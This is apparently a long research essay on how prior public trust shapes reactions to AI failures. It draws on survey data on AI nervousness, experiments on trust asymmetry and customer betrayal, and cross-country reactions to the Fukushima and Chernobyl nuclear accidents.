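American data narrow down when the jump happened. Pew Research Center (2026) has put its question about excitement and concern to Americans since 2021:

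| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and concern had hardly changed. It rose by 14 points over the following eight months, so the launch itself probably mattered less than what came after it. Millions of people tried the chatbot, the news filled with stories about AI, and prominent researchers issued public warnings, including an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Neither Pew's data nor Ipsos' can separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings.

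People seem to have become nervous about what AI would do later. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, 49% said AI had already profoundly changed their daily lives, about the same as in 2021, but the share who expected it to do so within three to five years rose by 7 points.

As nervousness rose in these 25 countries, trust in companies that use AI and the belief that AI has more benefits than drawbacks both rose by about 3 points. A researcher who tracked only trust would have missed the rise in nervousness, the largest shift in the series, and might have concluded that the public hadn't reacted. Studies of AI failures therefore need to measure nervousness as well as trust.

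### Did trusting countries become less nervous?

The release of ChatGPT can serve as a rough trial of the test described earlier, although it wasn't a safety failure. It was a shock that reached dozens of countries at about the same time, and pollsters had measured trust beforehand.

Across the 25 countries, the correlation between trust in AI companies in 2021 and the later rise in nervousness is −0.41. Nervousness tended to rise more slowly in more trusting countries, as the cushioning hypothesis predicts. It rose by 5 points in India and 6 in Turkey, the two most trusting countries, but by 20 in France and 14 in Canada, the two least trusting.

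This result is fragile, though. With 25 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so −0.41 is barely significant. It weakens to about −0.36 without India, and to −0.33 if the baseline is belief in AI's benefits instead of trust in companies. Neither is significant. The calculation also doesn't account for exposure. People in Canada may have heard and read more about ChatGPT in its first months than people in Turkey did.

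### Why later events moved opinion less

The averages barely moved after 2023, even though AI was often in the news. One explanation is that ChatGPT had already led many people to form their first firm opinion of AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were equally excited and concerned fell by 10 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has changed little since. If opinions are now firmer, a future failure may change them less than it would have in 2022, in both trusting and wary countries.

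But flat averages don't show that the public ignored later events. Ipsos and Pew ask these questions about once a year, so they could miss a scandal that angered people for three months. Rises in some countries could also cancel out falls in others. Stanford HAI notes that between 2024 and 2025 nervousness rose by 14 points in India, the sharpest increase of any country, while the average rose by only 2 or 3. Perhaps, also, no AI failure before the 2026 surveys was serious enough to move opinion in many countries at once.

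More specific opinions have kept changing too. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center, while general concern hardly moved. Worry about one harm can grow even when general concern is steady, and a failure that caused that harm could provoke a stronger reaction than the general figure suggests.

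### Where other surveys disagree

Gillespie's team at Melbourne found much less stability. It surveyed 17 countries in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and again in 2024. University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people in those countries had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full report on the survey, adds that the share who believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 50% to 41%, with declines in 15 of the 17 countries. The average on Ipsos' similar question rose slightly over roughly the same period.

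Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a favourable statement. The Melbourne team asks them to weigh benefits against risks, and lets them answer that the two are balanced. Someone who used to think the benefits were slightly greater and now thinks they are about equal no longer counts towards the Melbourne percentage, but might still agree with Ipsos' statement. The average answer in the Melbourne survey fell only from 4.4 to 4.1 on what appears to be a seven-point scale, so the 9-point fall in the percentage makes a modest change of opinion look large.

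The two surveys agree more about perceived risks and benefits than about trust. KPMG reports that concern about AI's risks rose in nine countries and fell in none, while perceived benefits stayed the same in most. That resembles the Ipsos pattern of more nervousness and steady belief in the benefits. The surveys still conflict on trust, since Ipsos found slightly more trust in AI companies in 2023 than in 2021. Both could be right, because KPMG asked about AI systems rather than companies and ran its second survey more than a year after the 2023 Ipsos survey.

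The Melbourne figures also give less reason to think that the order of countries is stable. In 2022, 71% of respondents in Brazil and 72% in India said the benefits outweighed the risks. By 2024, the share had fallen to 55% in India and to 44% in Brazil, the same as in Spain, so Brazil no longer belonged among the enthusiastic countries. The drop in the average answer was again smaller than the percentages suggest (from 5.0 to 4.5 in Brazil). But Brazil is also one of the three countries that moved most in Ipsos' data after 2023, so its position is less stable than the high correlations suggest.

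The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, raises doubt about which ranking has lasted. In 2021 Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% said it would mostly help and 28% said mostly harm. People in low-income regions were the most wary, according to the foundation's *A Digital World* (2022).

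That is nearly the reverse of the contrast between enthusiastic emerging economies and wary rich ones, which Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* calls a constant. The two findings can be partly reconciled, because the World Risk Poll covers many poor countries that Ipsos leaves out, and Ipsos' online samples in poorer countries are unrepresentative. The ranking that has lasted since 2021 may therefore reflect the views of well-connected people in middle-income and rich countries. It is little guide to how people in most of Africa would react to an AI failure.

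### What a lasting ranking can be used for

Nobody knows when an AI failure will happen, so the baseline usually has to come from the most recent survey. A stable ranking makes that survey usable even if it is old. On Ipsos' questions about benefits and trust in companies, a two-year-old figure is still a good guide to where a country stands, with a typical error of about 4 points. Nervousness is a worse baseline because its correlation between waves is 0.80, low enough that ordinary drift could be mistaken for a reaction.

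Stable differences in trust between countries don't make trust a good predictor of how a country reacts when AI fails. A country's latitude is also stable, but that isn't a reason to use it to forecast the reaction to an AI scandal.

The high correlations between waves also don't show how trusting countries responded to the events of those years. The two example countries started with 80% and 30% trust. After the failure they would stand at 75% and 15% under cushioning, 65% and 25% under disappointment, and 70% and 20% if trust made no difference. The first country stays ahead in all three cases. If every other country fell on the straight line through these two, the correlation between the polls before and after would be 1 each time, and only the size of the gap would differ.

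## What experiments show about prior trust and bad news

An experiment can show how much a single event changes people's trust better than polls a year apart can, because the researcher chooses the news and can ask participants beforehand what they think. Psychologists have used such experiments to study reactions to news about nuclear power and food since the early 1990s, and marketing researchers have asked a similar question about loyal customers. People who already trust an industry or a company usually take bad news about it more calmly. The main exceptions are failures that seem unfair or deceitful, which can anger the most loyal people most.

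### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that people come to trust slowly, but that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He drew on a survey in which people read 45 short news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Some items were good news, such as careful record-keeping, and others bad, such as falsified records. The plant was fictitious, and participants rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived record of the data, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it.

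One reason he gave is that bad events tend to be specific and visible, like an accident or a lie, while good ones are vague. For example, the news doesn't report that a reactor ran safely for a day.

Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a re-analysis of all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. The average was −4.73 for bad news and +3.07 for good news, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect of good news on average. The effect varied a lot between items. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job damaged trust the most, and cover-ups and lies to the government did slightly less damage. A serious accident that staff had brought under control did much less, as did an accident in another state. People seem to have cared more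 about how the managers behaved than about whether an accident had happened.

The survey relied on participants' predictions of how their trust would change, which may be inaccurate. The good and bad news items were also not always equally weighty, since it is hard to think of good news about a reactor that would matter as much as news that its operators were drunk.

The effect of news on trust also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a general policy. Eiser and White found that bad events moved trust by 5.10 points and good events by 2.50. For policies the gap was much smaller, at 4.35 for bad ones and 3.64 for good ones. In a follow-up study with new items, good and bad policies had practically the same effect. An AI failure is a single bad event, the kind of news for which Slovic's asymmetry is strongest. A new safety rule is a policy, so it may win back more trust than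 a story about an AI system that worked well.

In a later study, *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, Conchie and Burns surveyed 393 student nurses about how openly managers communicate risks at work and again found that trust fell more easily than it rose.

### Prior attitudes filter the news

Many people already disliked nuclear power when Slovic ran his survey. The bad news may have had more effect because it matched what they believed, a tendency called confirmatory bias. Eiser and White describe an experiment that tested this with six good and six bad events. Some participants learned that the events had happened in the nuclear industry, and others that they had happened in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the stronger effect for the nuclear industry, but good news did for the pharmaceutical industry. Studies of food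 additives found a similar reversal between colourings and vitamins. Some asymmetry remained, because single bad events outweighed single good ones even for pharmaceuticals.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) compared people who trusted an industry with people who didn't, in one survey about nuclear power and another about the food supply. After both good and bad news, people who distrusted the industry had less trust in it than the others did, but this is weak evidence because they probably had less trust to begin with. How they judged the news is better evidence. People who distrusted the nuclear industry found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it. They took a mishap as a sign of what the industry was like, while trusting people gave it less weight, which is the cushioning hypothesis at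 the level of individuals.

In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found partial support for both sides of this debate. Bad news outweighed good news overall, as Slovic had found. But people with clear views interpreted events to fit those views, so supporters and opponents read the same event differently. People in the middle still gave more weight to the bad news. If the same is true of AI, a country with many undecided people could react strongly to a failure even if its average level of trust is unremarkable.

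A real accident, Chernobyl in 1986, provided a rougher test. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before it, and then contacted them again. Opposition had grown modestly, including opposition to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. This fits filtering but doesn't prove it, because earlier attitudes would have predicted later ones just as well if supporters and opponents had all moved by the same amount.

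### When loyalty turns into anger

The best evidence for the disappointment hypothesis comes from research on customers. *Customer betrayal and retaliation* (Grégoire and Fisher, 2007) opens with a loyal Starbucks customer who bought a defective espresso machine from the company. When it didn't resolve his complaint, he took out advertisements against it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Grégoire and Fisher suggest that such stories may not be rare. Yet most of the earlier studies they reviewed had found that a strong relationship protects a company after a failure. One found that it reduced the desire for revenge when customers thought the company had little control over what went wrong.

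Researchers studying when customer loyalty backfires surveyed 226 airline passengers who had complained to a Canadian government agency after the airline failed to settle their problem. The passengers rated how good their relationship with the airline had been and how fair they found the outcome, the airline's procedures and its staff. Those with the strongest earlier relationship felt the most betrayed when they considered both the outcome and the airline's handling of the complaint unfair. If they considered either one fair, they felt relatively little betrayal. Passengers who felt betrayed were more likely to keep demanding compensation and to retaliate, for instance by criticizing the airline to others or seeking publicity.

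By itself, the earlier relationship had almost no correlation with betrayal (0.05) or retaliation (−0.04), and neither figure was significant. Grégoire and Fisher also measured trust, commitment and satisfaction separately, and passengers with more prior trust in the airline spread slightly less bad word of mouth (−0.16). This matters for AI because polls measure trust or excitement but seldom anything like a customer's commitment. People who merely think AI is reliable may have less reason to feel betrayed than the man with the espresso machine.

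The study also can't show how often loyal customers turn on a company. Every participant had been angry enough to complain to a government agency, so the study missed loyal passengers who had forgiven the airline. Only about 12% of the people the agency contacted replied, and they described their earlier relationship with the airline after the failure, which may have changed how they remembered it.

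Later research has narrowed down when a customer's strong relationship with a brand helps the brand and when it hurts. *Understanding the Opposing Role of Consumers' Brand Relationship* (Giuffredi-Kähr, Nyffenegger and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that when customers saw a brand as part of who they were, their attachment could protect it if a product performed badly, but could backfire if the event concerned the brand's values. *Double jeopardy* (2023), which used an experiment with 316 people and a survey of 492, found that online complainants with a strong relationship to a brand were forgiving if it had never failed them before, but wanted revenge after several failures.

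These findings agree with those of Brockner and colleagues on people who felt unfairly treated. A trusting public might well forgive the maker of a medical chatbot for one unforeseen error, but would be much less likely to forgive a cover-up or a third scandal.

### How people react when AI is wrong

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants could tie a cash bonus to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business-school applicants would do. People who had first seen the algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This would be a form of disappointment under one explanation mentioned in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), that people want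 perfect predictions from an algorithm and so have little tolerance for its mistakes.

People seem to find it harder to abandon chatbots than the simple forecasting models of 2015. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Trust started high and fell only when participants had evidence of errors. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

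A failure can damage trust only if someone reveals it. People who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad. A country with good investigative journalists and auditors may react to more AI failures than a country without them, whatever its level of trust.

People can also distrust AI that hasn't failed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system at nearly the same rate (45.1% and 44.4%). Both groups did this more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An experiment that measured only how many people reject AI advice after an error could not distinguish a reaction to the error from this general reluctance.

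Whom people blame depends on who seems to be in charge. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI didn't change significantly. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), by contrast, reports two experiments, the first with 720 people, in which a chatbot or a human assistant itself acted immorally. Participants thought worse of the offender and of the group it belonged to, and they judged AIs more harshly than humans. One company's scandal could therefore hurt the reputation of all chatbots, while an error by a doctor who uses AI might hurt only the doctor's.

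People's reactions may also depend on their alternatives to AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites evidence that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after equivalent failures, especially when the human is an expert or someone close to them. Perhaps people with a good doctor nearby would stop using a medical chatbot after a scandal, while people without one would keep using it.

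Not every experiment finds that errors reduce trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a study of about 40 people, trust in a robot fell after a round without errors and rose after a round with errors. The participants may simply have been getting used to the robot.

### From individuals to countries

Some recent studies compare trust in AI across countries, but they don't test how people react when AI fails. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) gave people in several countries 100 points, worth real money, and let them send some to an AI system. The amount sent was tripled, and the AI decided how much to return. Making the AI more humanlike affected trust differently in different places. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* used a similar game with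 397 people in Japan and 403 in the United States, and found national differences in how people cooperate with AI agents. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* found that both Chinese and American participants trusted AI more than people distant from them but less than people close to them. A direct test would measure trust in many countries, then a few weeks later show everyone the same report of an AI failure and measure trust again.

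Experiments on individuals broadly show that existing trust softens bad news unless the failure looks unfair or deceitful, but even a strong effect could be hard to see in national averages. Suppose a failure lowers trusting people's scores on a 100-point trust scale by 2 points and everyone else's by 6. Where 80% of people trust AI, the average falls by 2.8 points, and where 30% do, it falls by 4.8. These declines differ by only 2 points, which polling error or ordinary drift could easily hide.

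The harms in these experiments are also small. Participants lose a bonus, read about a fictitious plant or remember a lost suitcase. Most experiments end within about an hour, while a national scandal can last for years. *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014) found that online complainers' desire for revenge faded over time, but their desire to avoid the company grew. A poll taken the week after an AI failure might therefore overstate lasting anger and miss people who gradually stop using the technology.

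Participants in an experiment also learn about the failure only from the researcher. In a real country, newspapers decide how long to cover it, opposition parties may blame the government, and courts may take years to establish what happened. If a court finds that officials knew about a fault and concealed it, people who had blamed the failure on bad luck will start to see it as deceit. Two countries with the same level of trust could therefore react very differently to the same fault if only one had a court case that exposed the concealment.

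## The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the north-eastern coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant and cut power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people nearby had to leave their homes. People almost everywhere saw the news within a day or two, and within a month pollsters had asked people in more than 40 countries what they now thought of nuclear power. The accident is the best-documented case of many countries reacting to the same technological failure.

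Most of the data measure acceptance of nuclear power, which is different from trust. A person may want to keep reactors running because she worries about power cuts or climate change, even if she doubts that anyone supervises them properly. Only a few studies, in Switzerland, China and Japan, measured trust both before and after the accident. The larger comparisons can show whether acceptance before the accident predicts the reaction, but they are evidence about trust only to the extent that acceptance and trust are correlated.

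A country's acceptance of nuclear power before the accident was a poor predictor of how strongly it reacted. Countries that had been more accepting may have reacted slightly more strongly, but the relation is weak and depends on a handful of countries.

### Three analyses of the reaction

Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, used the WIN-Gallup poll, conducted in 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. Respondents said whether they favoured nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide the world's electricity, and what their view had been before the earthquake. Across 42 countries, Kim and colleagues found that national circumstances affected how far acceptance fell. They also concluded that opinion had changed fundamentally "regardless of the level of acceptance before the disaster", as we would expect if baseline attitudes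 made no difference.

Latré and colleagues re-analysed the same poll using responses from 23,331 people in 41 countries. Overall support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. It hardly changed in Spain and fell by 1 percentage point in Colombia, 14 in China and 19 in Iraq.

Latré and colleagues were mainly concerned that a poll of 23,331 people contains only 41 values for a national factor such as distance, one per country. An analysis that treats each person as a separate test of that factor will produce "significant" effects far too easily. They therefore used multilevel models, which separate differences between people from differences between countries and base the tests of national factors on the number of countries. Most of the effects of national context then disappeared.

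Bauer and colleagues compared opinion in 2011 with the average for 2008 to 2010. They used a database of published polls that one of them had collected over 25 years, rather than the WIN-Gallup poll.

| | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | WIN-Gallup, 42 countries | WIN-Gallup, 41 countries | Polls from before and after, 28 countries |
| Further from Japan | Larger fall | Smaller fall, but only because of Japan's neighbours | No significant relation |
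| Less press freedom | Larger fall | No significant relation overall | Smaller fall |
| More of the country's electricity from nuclear power | Smaller fall | No significant relation | No significant relation, but smaller falls in countries that had any reactors |

The three analyses disagree about distance and about press freedom, partly because each used a different set of countries. Kim's team included Morocco, where support supposedly rose by 20 points, and left out Germany, while Latré's team did the opposite. When Latré's team dropped China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, distance no longer mattered. They also found larger falls in support in countries that were building new reactors, but this result depended on China and Russia, and it disappeared when they used all four answers to the question instead of sorting people into supporters and opponents.

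In China, support for nuclear power fell steeply from 84%, even though the government had a large nuclear programme and tightly controlled the news. This may be because the government itself treated the accident as serious. It suspended approvals for new plants within a week, before WIN-Gallup's interviews had begun, so some people who turned against nuclear power may have been following the official line.

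National context explained the level of support for nuclear power much better than it explained reactions to the accident. In the models of Latré and colleagues, about a fifth of the variation in support was between countries, compared with 5% to 7% for opinions about AI in the ISSP survey. Countries thus differed more over nuclear power than they do over AI, yet their circumstances explained little about how they reacted.

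### Do people remember what they used to think?

WIN-Gallup measured opinion before the accident by asking people to recall their earlier views between 10 days and a month after it. People usually remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, which understates change. After a disaster that has filled the news for weeks, people may instead exaggerate the change, because they feel that such an event must have changed their minds. Latré and colleagues thought exaggeration more likely here, and Bauer and colleagues also argue that people overestimated how much their opinions had changed.

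The published figures don't clearly support the claim that people in the WIN-Gallup poll exaggerated how much their views had changed. Bauer's team measured acceptance of nuclear power as the share in favour among people who were either in favour or opposed. By that measure, Fukushima lowered acceptance by 9 or 10 points in 23 countries with polls from several years. The fall in the WIN-Gallup poll, also leaving out people without an opinion, was only 4.5 points. The countries and questions differ, so this doesn't prove that people forgot how much their views had changed, but it makes a general exaggeration doubtful.

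The database of Bauer and colleagues also has weaknesses. It covers 60 countries over 40 years, but more than four fifths of the possible entries are missing. Some polls asked whether people favoured nuclear energy in general, while others asked whether they wanted new plants or would accept one in their area. People are usually most favourable to nuclear energy in general and least favourable to a plant nearby, so support in a country can seem to fall because a pollster changed the question. When a year had several polls, the team kept the one most favourable to nuclear power.

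### Did more accepting countries react more strongly?

Bauer and colleagues found a weak tendency for more accepting countries to react more negatively (*r* = −0.29, 31 countries). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong disappointment effect or with none. The article also gives −0.15 for what appears to be the same correlation. After the researchers adjusted for national income, experience with nuclear power and other factors, the relation was close to zero and slightly positive (+0.07 in 23 countries and +0.12 in 11).

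A second analysis in the article seems to give more support to the disappointment hypothesis. It sorted 23 countries into three groups by their average acceptance and its trend before the accident:

| Group | Average acceptance before (0 to 1) | Average change after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania | 0.67 | −42 |
| 18 others, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States | 0.46 | −19 |
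| Greece | 0.14 | −12 |

Net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) fell most in the most accepting group and least in Greece, as we would expect if disappointment drove the change.

But Lithuania alone accounts for most of the difference. Its net support fell 99 points, from +19 to −80, a far larger drop than in nearly all the other countries. If the group's average includes that figure, net support in the other three countries fell by about 23 points on average, not much more than in the 18 countries in the middle. Support in Greece could not fall much, because its acceptance of 0.14 means that about 86% of people with an opinion already opposed nuclear power.

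An average also hides how many people have no firm opinion. Acceptance of 50% could mean that a country is split into two firmly opposed camps, or that most people have never thought much about reactors. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, quote the risk researcher Ortwin Renn's conclusion that Chernobyl had a larger and more lasting effect on opinion where more people had been indifferent beforehand, as well as where more fallout had landed. That fits the British study of genetically modified food in which people in the middle gave more weight to bad news. Researchers could easily test the idea for AI if surveys published the share of undecided people alongside the average.

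### The reaction to Chernobyl was a better predictor

Bauer and colleagues distinguish two explanations of how people react to an accident. In the "event and effect" model, an accident makes opinion of nuclear power worse everywhere, and physical facts such as distance or the number of reactors determine how much. They prefer a "challenge and response" model, in which people far from the danger interpret an accident through their society's memories of nuclear power. Because these memories differ between countries, the same news can produce very different reactions.

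If this is right, a country's reaction to one accident should help predict its reaction to the next. In the 11 countries with polls from before and after both Fukushima and the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the correlation between the two reactions was 0.84, much stronger than any correlation with baseline acceptance.

A country's reaction to a past accident might predict its reaction to the next one better than baseline acceptance does. Baseline acceptance only measures what people think while nothing is going wrong. A country's reaction to Chernobyl reflected its newspapers, political parties and protest movements, and how firmly people held their opinions. Many of these were still there 25 years later.

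Exposure to radiation can't easily explain the correlation. In 1986, opposition in Europe rose more where more fallout had landed, and the effects were stronger among people in contaminated areas and among pregnant women and farmers in Sweden. The fallout that reached Europe from Fukushima was tiny, so something other than physical danger must have carried over from 1986. Bauer and colleagues believe it was memory of Chernobyl. But lasting features of a country could have had the same effect without anyone thinking back to 1986. Germany, for example, had a strong anti-nuclear movement at the time of both accidents, which might have mobilised people in 2011 even if Chernobyl had never happened.

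The correlation of 0.84 is based on only 11 countries, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 0.48 to 0.96. Chance is unlikely to explain the correlation, but the true relation could be much weaker. Adjusting for other factors hardly changes the result, but the adjustment adds five more variables, which is too many for it to be informative with so few countries. Ten of the countries are in Western Europe, and the other is the United States.

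Italy's net support fell the most both times, by 57 points after Chernobyl and 51 after Fukushima, and a single country so far from the rest can raise a correlation a lot. But the pattern also appears in other countries. Net support in Denmark, France, Germany and the United States fell by an average of 32 points after Chernobyl and 22 after Fukushima. Belgium, Finland and Ireland belong to a group whose net support fell by an average of 15 points after Chernobyl, and each lost less than 9 points after Fukushima.

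Other figures for Chernobyl conflict with Bauer's. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, cite estimates by Renn in which opposition grew by more than 30% in Finland and Greece immediately after Chernobyl, and hardly at all in the United States. In Bauer's data, the reaction was milder in Finland and Greece than in the United States. Since Finland and Greece reacted fairly calmly to Fukushima, using Renn's figures would make the correlation between reactions to the two accidents much weaker, and might eliminate it. Timing may explain the conflict, because Bauer's team compared yearly figures and could have missed a brief surge of opposition.

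Countries' reactions to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 were also practically unrelated to their reactions to Chernobyl in 1986 (a correlation of 0.08 across 11 countries) or Fukushima in 2011. Perhaps Three Mile Island was too mild to be remembered much outside the United States. If so, a country's reaction to one failure helps predict its reaction to the next only if the first was severe.

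AI has not yet had an accident comparable to Chernobyl. The nearest equivalent is the jump in nervousness about AI after the release of ChatGPT, which was largest in Italy. By Bauer's reasoning, that jump may predict Italians' reaction to a serious AI failure better than their level of trust does, but this can't be tested until such a failure happens.

### Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan both planned to expand nuclear power before 2011, and their publics then reacted in opposite ways. Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, brought together three British and two Japanese surveys with similar questions:

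| % who agree | Britain 2005 | Britain 2010 | Britain Aug 2011 | Japan Jan 2007 | Japan July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would accept new nuclear plants if they helped to tackle climate change | 54 | 56 | 54 | 33 | 22 |
| I would support new plants if they were safer | 53 | – | – | 41 | 30 |
| Current rules are sufficient to control nuclear power | 32 | – | – | 19 | 9 |

On the last question, about trust in regulation, the share of people in Japan who thought the rules sufficient fell by half, and the share who thought them insufficient doubled from 30% to 60%. Trust had been lower in Japan than in Britain from the start. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) points to a series of earlier Japanese accidents, including one at a uranium plant in Tokai that killed two workers and a steam explosion at Mihama that killed four.

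The comparison appears to favour the cushioning hypothesis, because the more trusting country stayed calm and the less trusting one lost most of its trust. But the accident happened in Japan, so exposure could account for the whole difference. The Japanese surveys were also four years apart, so some of the trust may have been lost earlier, when an earthquake in July 2007 caused a leak of radioactive water at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

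It is unclear whether British trust changed after the accident, because nobody repeated the question about rules. In August 2011, 31% of people were confident that the country could handle a major nuclear accident, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. British acceptance of nuclear power didn't collapse. The share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits fell from 36% in 2010 to 28% in 2011, though part of that fall may be due to the change in method, since the 2010 survey was face to face and the 2011 survey was online.

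Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that many Britons blamed the earthquake and the tsunami, which they did not expect in Britain. Similarly, people's attitudes after Chernobyl had depended on whether they blamed the reactor and its operators or nuclear technology in general. Poortinga (2014) adds that the argument for using nuclear power to combat climate change had divided nuclear power's traditional opponents. Ten days after the tsunami, the environmentalist George Monbiot wrote in the *Guardian* that Fukushima had persuaded him to support nuclear power, because an old plant had suffered a terrible disaster and, as far as anyone then knew, the radiation had killed nobody.

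Two independent inquiries in Japan reached a harsher verdict in 2012, finding that the accident was man-made and preventable, and that the operator, the regulators and the government had failed to take basic precautions against a foreseeable danger. According to the research on employees and customers, this kind of failure makes people feel betrayed. But people had decided that someone was negligent before these findings came out, and most of the collapse in Japanese trust had already happened, as the survey of July 2011 shows.

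Alarm in Japan later faded somewhat. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022) reports online surveys in which about two thirds of people were concerned about nuclear safety in 2013 and a little over half in 2016. The paper's interpretation is that concern had returned nearly to its level before the disaster, but this is a guess because the 2010 survey didn't ask about nuclear safety.

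### Studies that measured trust

A Swiss study, *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013), comes closest to a direct test because it asked the same 790 people about their trust five months before Fukushima and again directly after it. Average trust fell, but people's trust before the accident strongly influenced their trust afterwards. At both times, trust strongly affected how they judged the risks and benefits of nuclear power, and those judgements determined whether they accepted it.

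This shows that trust matters for acceptance, and that people's earlier opinions still predict their later ones after an accident. It doesn't show that trust reduced the accident's effect, because earlier trust would predict later trust just as well if everyone had lost the same amount. The same researchers also followed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland through three surveys, the last of them in October 2011. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports that the average change was moderate and that people's earlier attitudes influenced how they interpreted the accident. Kristiansen and colleagues found that Swiss opinion of nuclear power recovered only slightly between 2012 and 2014.

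China reacted more sharply. Huang and colleagues surveyed 300 residents of Lianyungang, the city next to the Tianwan nuclear plant, in August 2008, and another 368 within a month of the accident. They scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Average score | August 2008 | March–April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Trust in the government | 3.15 | 2.81 |
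| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 |

Acceptance fell twice as much as trust, so a researcher who had only acceptance figures, as in most of the international comparisons, would have overstated the loss of trust.

The two surveys also allow a rough test of the cushioning hypothesis. Before the accident, each extra point of trust went with about 0.27 points more acceptance. If trust had cushioned the shock, trusting people would have kept more of their acceptance, and the gap between them and distrustful people would have widened. If trusting people had instead been disappointed, the gap would have narrowed. It barely changed. After the accident, each extra point of trust went with about 0.30 points more acceptance, which isn't significantly different. The test is imperfect because the two surveys questioned different people, and Huang and colleagues measured trust in the second group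 only after the accident had already lowered it.

Residents within 20 kilometres of the Tianwan plant had been more accepting than those living 20 to 40 kilometres away, and their acceptance then fell furthest. Disappointment could explain this, but so could fear, because an accident there would have put them in the most danger.

Three years later the team surveyed the area a third time. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports that trust and acceptance had partly recovered, and that acceptance had recovered most in the groups where it had fallen most. But more people than before the accident still opposed a nuclear plant in their own city. A forecast of how a public will react to an AI failure should therefore specify how long after the failure it applies, since polls taken three weeks and three years afterward could support different conclusions.

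### Why some countries gave up nuclear power

Germany, Switzerland and Italy turned away from nuclear power after Fukushima, while Britain and France largely did not. The size of the change in public opinion doesn't explain the difference. Latré and colleagues point out that support fell heavily in China and Russia, but both governments kept their nuclear programmes. Swiss opinion changed only moderately, yet Switzerland decided to phase out its reactors.

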